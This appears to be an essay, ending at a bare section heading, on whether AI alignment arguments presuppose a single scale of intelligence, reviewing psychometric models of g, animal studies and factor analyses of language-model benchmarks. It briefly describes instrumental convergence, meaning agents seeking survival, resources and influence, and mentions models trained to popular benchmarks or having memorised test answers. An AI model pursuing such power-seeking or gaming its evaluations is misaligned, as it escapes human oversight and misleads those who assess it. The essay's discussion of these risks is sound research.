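# Do the core arguments about AI alignment hold if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills?

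## What would it mean for intelligence to be one thing or many?

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Much of the worry that alignment could fail badly in advanced systems rests on four arguments: the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, the sharp left turn, and the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. People usually state these arguments as though intelligence were a single quantity. The bundle view instead holds that intelligence is a collection of partly independent skills with no single cause behind them. Psychologists have argued over these two views for more than a century, mostly with humans in mind.

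The AI systems of 2026 make the question harder to avoid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced a model of that name as the world's most intelligent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale, seems to support that claim, with Astra scoring 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 164. But the scores differ by subject. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in math but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a different gap in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

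We have to decide how much each skill counts before we can say whether such a system is more intelligent than Fable, or than a person who could never prove the theorem but always understands what a colleague is asking for. The scores don't determine those weights. This is also a problem for the four arguments, because each normally includes a phrase that presupposes an answer to this question.

- The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means. The phrase "level of intelligence" is part of the thesis itself.
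- Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival, resources and influence. The usual condition is that the agents have a sufficient level of intelligence, so here the single quantity comes with a threshold.
- The sharp left turn is a predicted moment when a system's abilities spread quickly to many new domains while its alignment fails to follow. Descriptions of it tend to treat "capabilities" as one thing that takes off all together.
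- The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment is about how far things learned in training carry over to situations unlike the training. It sets "capabilities", again in the lump, against alignment, as if each had one distance that it travels.

### Three claims behind "general intelligence"

"General intelligence" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. The statistical claim is that test-takers who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarize in a factor called g. The causal claim is that a single underlying ability produces the good performance across unrelated tasks. The breadth claim is only that a system succeeds at many different tasks.

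Imagine a box that contains a chess engine, a calculator and a route planner, plus a switch that sends each request to the right program. The box has some breadth, and its maker could keep adding programs, but it has no general capacity. Doubling the strength of the chess engine would leave the arithmetic and the routes unchanged. If the maker sells the box at several prices, with better programs of all three kinds in the more expensive versions, scores on the three tasks will correlate strongly across the range. The correlation exists because the maker spends more on every program in the expensive versions, not because any box has a general capacity.

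Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put the same separation into symbols. They write *f(t)* for a model's success on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and define generality as the average of *f(t)* over some range of tasks. The causal claim, which they call realism, adds a hidden quantity *I*, the model's "intelligence", from which every *f(t)* derives. The average exists whether or not *I* does, so generality cannot establish the causal claim. In their example, an engineer gets a robot to play handball, badminton and polo by training it on all three, without positing any "athletic intelligence". They also say that no finite *I* could serve three sports with conflicting demands. This seems too strong, because if *I* can be a list of three numbers, one per sport, it can reproduce any set of scores. The causal claim has content only when *I* consists of far fewer numbers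 than there are tasks to explain.

Correlation is a fact about groups. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, stress that g describes a sample of test-takers and does not measure how general any one of them is. They also show that breadth is hard to judge from scores alone. In their example, two agents attempt six tasks and both average 0.625. One agent scores something on every task, while the other fails two tasks completely and so looks narrower. Sorting the items by difficulty reverses this impression. The agent with two failures is reliable on easy items and falls off sharply on harder ones, while the other is inconsistent at every difficulty and gets everything in one subject area wrong. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call an agent fully general if it covers all tasks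 up to some level of difficulty. They measure capability separately, as the area under the curve of success against difficulty, and find that generality and capability can diverge in individuals.

### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) give the fullest recent criticism of the single scale. They reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They point out that talk of an intelligence explosion depends on this model, since a curve that shoots upward must have some quantity on its vertical axis. They find the model in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where machines pass the human baseline and eventually reach "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual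 wherewithal".

Their main argument is that any single scale of intelligence depends on how its builder weights different tasks. To build one, you would list every type of cognitive task, give each a weight, measure a system on all of them, and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that penalizes gross incompetence at anything important. The system might score 3.56 on one such scale, but another scale with equally plausible weights could produce a very different number. Using human performance as the yardstick does not help much, because it favors tasks humans happen to be good at, such as learning language, over ones they struggle with, such as abstract logic.

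Some real models already resemble Models X and Y. Epoch AI's composite puts GPT-6 Astra two points above Claude Fable 5.1. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which uses a different composite, Astra scores 61, five points below Fable 5.1. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose eleven domains where they expect frontier AI to matter most, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark, though they call it bad at software engineering.

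Still, the argument from weights depends partly on how strongly skills are correlated, which is an empirical question. If skills rose and fell together, nearly any sensible weighting would produce the same ranking, and it wouldn't matter that the choice of weights was arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel more or less grant this when they write that a linear scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations are weak. They also accept that a chess machine is narrower than a human by almost any plausible metric, so some comparisons don't depend on the choice of weights. The two indices that disagree about Astra and Fable are comparing systems of similar ability.

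They think AI is likely to have "strange intelligence" rather than a humanlike mind, with superhuman ability in some domains, subhuman ability in others, and sometimes both within a single domain. The idea extends the philosopher Susan Schneider's notion of "savant systems", which exceed human ability in at least one respect and fall short of ordinary adults in others. Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to come before superintelligence might be caught off guard. Some of the deficits she describes, such as trouble with counting, belong to earlier chatbots, and newer models have different weaknesses. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes a model that took over a small keyboard with no public instructions and wrote six games for it from a single prompt. When asked to re-create a famous literature course, the same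 model first produced a website that was accurate but joyless, and it did not flag the problem. Its skill profile is still uneven, or "jagged", but the weaknesses are now lapses of taste and judgment.

If AI is a bundle of separate skills, we can infer little about its overall competence from passing or failing one test. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but it may still be competent at other things, just as humans are despite falling for optical illusions. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine is broadly competent either. Composite scores have the same weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the top two models on Epoch AI's index both fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

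The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made a bolder version of the case nine years earlier. Kelly objected to charts that treat intelligence like loudness in decibels, with animals at the quiet end, geniuses further up and AI off the chart. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on such a scale. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that no single machine will do everything better than people, since every design involves trade-offs.

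Neither conclusion follows from the animal examples. A machine that beat humans at every skill would be smarter in a clear sense, however many skills there are. The trade-off has also held up poorly as a forecast. Kelly expected a do-everything mind to be passable at many things and very good at none, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the math benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. One can still reject the idea that a general capacity exists as a thing in the head, as a New Atlantis commentary on the essay does. It accepts the statistical claim that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others, but rejects the causal claim and denies that this pattern makes intelligence one thing.

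*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers often hold views on this question without stating them. In the paper's terms, realists believe that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all of this. A desert ant, for example, gets home across featureless ground by tracking distance and direction. That method would work badly in a forest, where an animal does better to use landmarks. For a pluralist, the two animals are solving different problems, so ranking them makes no sense. Many people hold a position between the two, for instance by believing in a universal process but testing one domain at a time.

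Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with strict pluralism. If every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. The bundle view is milder, since it allows comparison skill by skill. They also observe that realists tend to worry about superintelligent agents with universal instrumental goals, while pluralists tend to worry about harms in particular settings, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice. That may well describe the two camps, but the connection is not a logical one. Someone could deny that any general capacity exists and still fear a system that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion but has poor judgment about everything else.

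### One number without one mechanism

The best-known formal scale turns out not to need the causal claim. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions from psychology and distilled them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments of this kind. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

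IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment, which carries little weight, and badly almost everywhere else. Its Υ is therefore lower than that of a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. The formula doesn't depend on how an agent works inside. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, with no particular set required, so the box with three programs gets a score like any other agent. Oldenburg and colleagues class the definition as realist because its weights make all environments comparable on a single scale. That is a fair description of how the definition compares agents, but the definition also allows an agent's intelligence to be a bundle of separate skills.

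Critics can challenge the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. K also depends on the choice of reference computer. Switching computers shifts K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights are powers of two, so a shift of ten bits can change a weight about a thousandfold, and a Model Y is possible here too. K is also uncomputable, so nobody can calculate an exact score. The definition does establish that one number can make sense without one mechanism. It is less clear what anyone could learn about a particular agent from that number, since agents with very different strengths can have the same total.

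### Replacing the level with a profile

To test whether each of the four arguments needs a single scale, we can write out its premises and replace any mention of a level of intelligence, or of capabilities as a whole, with a skill profile. A skill profile lists the system's level on each skill without combining them into a total. After the replacement, a premise may fail because it was true only of a single quantity, it may hold only for some profiles or with an extra assumption, or it may hold as before.

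The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass humans at all intellectual activities, including designing machines, and so could design even better ones. The argument also works for a machine with uneven skills, as long as it is superhuman at designing machines. But the conclusion is then narrower. The next machine will be better at whatever its designer knows how to improve, and the argument gives no reason to think that this includes, for example, judging what people want.

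Profiles also involve arbitrary choices. Someone has to decide what counts as one skill, and the measured level of a skill can depend heavily on the test set-up. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software around the model, and 99.9% with a provider's adapter. This is probably a smaller problem for the substitution than for a universal ranking, since a premise usually depends on only a few skills.

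The biggest change concerns order. On a single scale, two systems are either level or one is higher. Profiles are only partly ordered. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every skill and higher on at least one. If each system leads somewhere, neither dominates. Here are three invented systems with skill levels out of ten, and their averages under three weightings:

| System | Proving theorems | Software engineering | Understanding requests | Equal weights | Half the weight on theorems | Half the weight on requests |
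|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.00 | 6.75 | 5.25 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4.33 | 4.50 | 3.75 |

Whether A or B is more intelligent depends on how much weight each skill gets. C comes last as long as every skill gets some weight, because A and B both dominate it. On Lee's figures for math and software engineering, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 compare the way A and B do, with each model ahead in one of the two skills.

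If skills were independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems dominates the other would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n skills, which is one in four for three skills and one in 512 for ten. At the opposite extreme, every system would solve all tasks up to its own limit of difficulty and none beyond it. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that of two such perfectly general agents, the more capable one dominates. In that case, "level of intelligence" would be an exact description. Where real minds and machines fall between these extremes depends on how strongly their skills are correlated.

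## Do human and animal abilities spring from one source?

Humans who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared how boys at an English preparatory school ranked in their lessons, in music and in pitch discrimination, the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Even Classics and pitch discrimination correlated at 0.66, and the lowest correlation in Spearman's table was 0.40. Spearman's chief result for this school came from only 22 boys, but later researchers have found the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, in many populations.

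Spearman concluded that all these activities draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets leave open whether there is one function or several, which is most of what psychologists have argued about since. Spearman also noted that the school's best musician was far from the top intellectually. Abilities can be correlated across a group even if many of its members are much better at some than at others.

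The factor g, a single number per person, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. That leaves about half of the differences between people's scores unexplained by g. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, notes that tables of test correlations often contain low, zero and even negative values, despite the name "positive manifold".

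Spearman's original theory had only a general factor, g, plus a skill peculiar to each test. It failed because the tests within some groups, such as verbal tests, correlate more strongly with each other than g can explain. Most psychologists now use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as spelling or rotating a shape in the mind, are at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (using what one has learned), and g is at the top. John Carroll based this hierarchy on a reanalysis of more than 460 datasets. John Horn, whose name is also on the model, thought g was a hodgepodge of distinct abilities.

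### How separate parts can produce g

Whenever a set of tests all correlate positively, a general factor follows from the algebra. Suppose that *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible, and here it is simply the total score. Its share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

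For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, this comes to 55%, and each of the nine remaining components accounts for 5%. So a figure of 40–60% is a rough measure of how strongly the tests correlate, but it doesn't explain why they do. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi generated random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average, even though no common cause had produced the correlations.

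Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that independent causes could produce the correlations. Imagine that the mind contains *N* small elements, which Thomson called bonds. They all vary equally between people, and strength in one is no guide to strength in another. A test score is the sum of whichever elements the test uses. One test draws at random on a fraction p₁ of the elements and another on a fraction p₂, so on average they share p₁p₂N of them. That shared part is the covariance of the two scores, and their variances are p₁N and p₂N. The expected correlation is therefore

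r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If each test uses half the elements, the correlation between any two tests is 0.5, and ten such tests yield the 55% above. So a pure bundle reproduces the observed pattern without any general capacity.

Shalizi tried a version of this with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests and 1,000 simulated people. Only three abilities contributed to every test, but one factor described 47.8% of the variance. That figure was high by chance, as the average over a thousand runs was 29%. Shalizi also concedes that the model makes g look too good, because the simulated scores passed a statistical test for a single factor, and real intelligence tests fail it.

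In *A Gaggle of g's* (2025), Tredoux objects that Thomson's model assumes the general intelligence it was meant to replace. Every element can add points on any test, so the elements amount to a "reservoir of general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". The objection is partly right, because if we compare only people whose elements add up to the same total, the expected correlation between tests disappears. The total therefore plays the same statistical role as g, and Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), call the two models "statistically indistinguishable". But the total is not a mechanism, so strengthening one element in a thousand would barely change any score, whereas strengthening a true general capacity would raise all of them.

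### Bottlenecks and mutual help

Thomson never specified what the elements were, and Conway and colleagues regard this as the model's main weakness. Their alternative is process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016. In this theory, most test items need some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, plus some processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material. No single process is necessary for every item. For an item that needs both kinds, the probability of a correct answer is

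P = 1/(1 + e^−(G − b₁)) × 1/(1 + e^−(S − b₂))

where *G* is the person's combined ability on the executive processes that the item uses, *S* is the same for the specific processes, and b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties of the two parts. Strong spatial processes can make up for weak spatial ones, because they add together inside *S*. They can't make up for weak executive processes, because the formula multiplies the two parts. Someone whose abilities exactly match both difficulties has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Unlimited spatial talent would raise that only to 50%. Weak executive processes therefore hold a person back on many tests at once, which makes the scores correlate.

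The theory works in simulation. Conway and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated people 200 independent processes each, with about 20 used on any item. The resulting scores fit a standard hierarchy with g at the top, and fluid reasoning was the broad ability closest to g, as it is in real data. The theory also predicts that several executive processes each contribute separately to g, but in three existing datasets, only one measure of executive function did. Conway and colleagues mostly blame the methods of the earlier studies, and the tasks do mix several processes. Another possible explanation is the claim in the title of a 2024 paper, *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*. If that is right, at least part of what looks like a set of executive processes is a single property, speed.

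Mutualism explains the correlations through development. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues borrowed a model from ecology in which species help each other grow. A larger vocabulary, for instance, helps a child to reason, and better reasoning helps the child to learn words. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, write the growth of skill *i* as

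dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

In this equation, xᵢ is the current level of the skill, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. The first term describes growth without help, which starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows to nothing as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from all the other skills, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of skill *j*'s effect on skill *i*. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each skill reaches its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

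If two skills each have a limit of 1 and help each other at a strength of 0.2, both settle at 1.25. If the first skill's limit were 2, it would settle at about 2.29, and the second would reach 1.46 although its own limit hadn't changed. Across a population, this mutual help makes the skills correlate even if people's limits on different skills are independent. With equal links between all skills, the model implies exactly the same covariances as a model with one general factor. The links can be few and weak, which fits the fact that training one skill usually does little for unrelated ones.

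The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g appears stable from about age three, whereas the correlations should strengthen through childhood if mutualism is right. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that he had misread the model's predictions.

All of these models can fit the test scores, but they predict different results when one part improves. Improving a single general capacity raises every skill, while improving one of Thomson's elements does almost nothing. In process overlap theory, fixing a weak executive process helps with many tasks until something else becomes the bottleneck. In mutualism, one skill's growth gradually raises others. The arguments about AI depend on which model is closest to the truth, and we can't tell that from correlations alone.

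### The evidence for a common cause

Different sets of tests mostly yield the same g factor, which suggests that g is not just a byproduct of which tests psychologists chose. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave three test batteries to the same people. The resulting g factors correlated above 0.95, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper mainly about AI systems. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries.

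This is good evidence that g isn't arbitrary, but Thomson's model predicts the same result. If two batteries of ten tests draw on one pool of elements and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the two total scores will correlate at 0.91. Factor analysis removes what is peculiar to each test, which raises the expected correlation to 1. Any large and varied battery therefore estimates the same total. The nature of g is also less clear than its stability. *More than just 1 g* discusses the old puzzle that fluid reasoning is the broad ability closest to g, while the individual subtests closest to g are often tests of crystallized knowledge.

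Genetic studies also find that variants linked to higher scores on one test tend to be linked to higher scores on others, and researchers have extracted a genetic g from seven tests in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A bundle theorist can reply that one gene may influence many separate processes, or one process that many tests use. Shalizi adds that if each of Thomson's elements is independently heritable, their total will be heritable too.

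More detailed genetic results don't point to a single source. According to *Multivariate genomic architecture of cortical thickness and surface area at multiple levels of analysis*, the genetic overlap between g and brain structure varies across the cortex. *General intelligence and executive functioning are overlapping but separable* found that only 76 of the 1,672 variants linked to g or executive function were linked to both. The true overlap may be much larger, since such studies detect only some of the relevant variants.

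The brain evidence is harder to reconcile with a pure bundle view. The neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues have described a "multiple-demand network" of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) studied 80 patients with brain damage. Patients with more damage to this network had larger losses of fluid intelligence, while damage to the language regions instead predicted problems with verbal fluency. This is close to causal evidence, because it concerns what happens when part of the brain stops working.

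Still, the network consists of several regions that may do different jobs, so the executive processes of process overlap theory could be located there. A bundle theorist can accept that, though less easily if they think of the mind as thousands of equal elements that tests sample at random. On that view, a lesion anywhere should lower most scores slightly, but lesions in some places clearly lower them much more. The findings fit best with a limited set of widely shared processes alongside many specialized ones.

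### Where abilities come apart

Some people with global aphasia, a nearly complete loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, typically leaves people much better at talking than at spatial tasks such as copying a pattern with blocks. Shalizi argues that nobody would have predicted either mix of abilities from factor analysis. Savants' abilities can be even more uneven. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher who could use more than fifteen languages to some degree but could not look after himself.

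These cases show that high ability in one area doesn't require high ability everywhere. They don't refute the claim that a common cause explains part of the variation among healthy people, since defenders of g also accept that specific abilities exist. Critics have even cited selective damage as evidence against Thomson's model, for the reason just given about lesions, although van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence for this criticism is robust.

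Abilities may also be less closely related among people who score high. In 1927 Spearman reported that tests correlate less among able people, and called this a law of diminishing returns. menghu's digest of Arthur Jensen's book *The g Factor* also reports that g accounts for less of the variance in the upper half of the IQ distribution, and specific abilities account for more. Process overlap theory explains the pattern by proposing that someone with weak executive processes struggles with almost everything, so their scores stay close together. Once those processes are good enough, differences in verbal or spatial skill show up in the scores.

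Researchers dispute the size of the effect, and some suspect it is an artifact. If a test is too easy, the best test-takers all score near the maximum, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. Aja Murray and colleagues (2013) showed that such skewed scores can produce the same pattern as the effect. A meta-analysis by Diana Blum and Heinz Holling (2017) nonetheless supported the effect. If it is real, it complicates extending a single human scale upward to superhuman minds, because skills would correlate least at the top of the human range, where the extension starts.

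### Animals

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed the search for g in other species. They concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor measured it, particularly in primates. In a well-known experiment, Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including a maze and a test of odor discrimination. All the scores correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance.

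By the formula above, 38% corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.23, even though it sounds close to the human figure. With only five tasks, the first component would account for 20% of the variance even if the scores were completely unrelated. A curious mouse may also do well on several tasks because it explores more, and Matzel's team found that exploration went with faster learning.

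The broader evidence is weaker still. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between cognitive measures in non-human animals and found an average of 0.185. If ten tests all correlated at that level, the first component would explain 27% of the variance, about half the 55% it would explain if they correlated at 0.5. Measurement error probably accounts for some of the gap. It is hard to test a bird ten times under identical conditions, or to know whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it wasn't hungry, and noisy scores correlate weakly even when the underlying abilities correlate strongly. The average is still positive, so the animal data offer some support for shared causes, but not much for a dominant one.

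### Differences between minds and the machinery inside one

Correlations across a group can be a poor guide to how any one individual works. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more. No amount of data comparing typists with each other would reveal that effect.

*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* says the theory of general intelligence makes this kind of leap, from a factor found across people to a psychological process inside each of them. Van der Maas and colleagues say that a general factor in test scores does not imply a general intelligence module in the brain. For comparison, when Shalizi analyzed the attributes of different car models, the leading factor was roughly size. Bigger cars had more power, more weight and worse gas mileage, but size is not a component inside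 them.

Weak correlations among animal abilities don't show that a crow or a mouse lacks a general way of learning, just as strong correlations among human abilities don't show that we have one. If every human had exactly the same powerful, general learning mechanism, it could be essential to every item on every test and still contribute nothing to g, because factor analysis only picks up things that vary between people. Arguments about AI need not depend on g, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that it is not his main evidence. To learn how a particular mind is organized, we have to see which other abilities change when injury, training or direct intervention alters one part of it.

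## Do AI systems' test scores rise together?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and this tendency is stronger than in people. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's analysis paragraph swaps the last two figures, but its summary gives them in the expected order.) People's scores on different tests of mental ability correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

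AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a pattern called a positive manifold, so the statistical claim about general intelligence is true of them. This doesn't show that a single ability produces the scores. Separate skills can rise together for other reasons, as they can in people, and some of those reasons are specific to AI. For example, companies build each model to beat the last one on much the same tests.

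### One large factor

The early factor studies used models that are now obsolete, so they are mostly of historical interest. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three factors together explained 82% of the variance, but with so few models the statistical fit was poor. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability.

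Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but found only one, a mix of knowledge and reading. They suggest that the general factor might look stronger than it does in people because the tests had a median of 300 questions, which leaves little room for luck, and because none covered spatial ability. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

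More recent models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. The researchers then gave ten models and a small group of people tests that neuropsychologists use. In one test, the player looks for a token hidden in one of several boxes, and each time the player finds it, it moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. People did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so their difficulty was remembering. The models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the picture, although the text contained no new information.

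Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to struggle in the same conditions as the people. For the other eight models, the correlation with the human pattern of difficulty was near zero or negative. AI models can therefore share a strong common factor and still have skill profiles very different from ours. The factor also depends on which tests are included. Scores on a set of picture puzzles barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks.

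### Has the factor weakened?

If every company follows the same recipe, their models should differ mainly in how far along they are. Krakauer argues that this was roughly the case in 2023 and early 2024 but has since changed. The data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025, with 58% of the possible scores missing. To compare models over time, Krakauer uses four benchmarks with fairly good coverage: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (programming).

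| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second factor may have emerged then, separating models that search deeply on hard problems from those that recall a broad range of facts.

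Four models are too few to support this, and Krakauer says that the second factor remains unconfirmed. The four models may not even share a first factor. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, the first component explained at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty, and chance would produce that figure more often with four models. On some of the benchmarks, the best models were also scoring near the maximum by then, which weakens correlations just as it does when a test is too easy for people.

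A better comparison adds GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and has seven models in each of the two middle periods. In this comparison, the share falls from 92% to 77%. The link between test scores may really have weakened, but the samples are still tiny.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component, finds that most of the benchmarks then correlate negatively, and takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. Much of the negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. The remainders for each model therefore add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities with that constraint must correlate at about −0.25 on average. Krakauer's average is −0.24. The exceptions are more informative.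 MATH still correlates positively with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), so difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work look like partly separate skills.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores would correlate even if the skills were unrelated. Krakauer checked for this by measuring how far each model was above or below the typical score for its release date. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Release date therefore inflates the factor but doesn't account for most of it. The inflation is worst for benchmarks with a long history. Epoch AI cites a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with results from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on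 almost any benchmark.

Model size and the computing power used in training are other possible explanations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

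But if a larger network gives an AI system a better general capacity, controlling for size also removes the evidence for that capacity. Like the size of Shalizi's cars, a parameter count describes the whole system, and a larger network could raise scores by improving one ability or thousands.

Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that absorbs more of that text will improve on many tests at once, even if it stores separate facts and tricks for each one. Companies also know which benchmarks people watch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares some AI training to a high school that teaches to the SAT. In the worst case, a model has already seen the questions and memorized the answers. If a company prepares its models for every popular test, their scores will rise together whether the models have one general ability or many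 separate skills.

### Deep and contingent worlds

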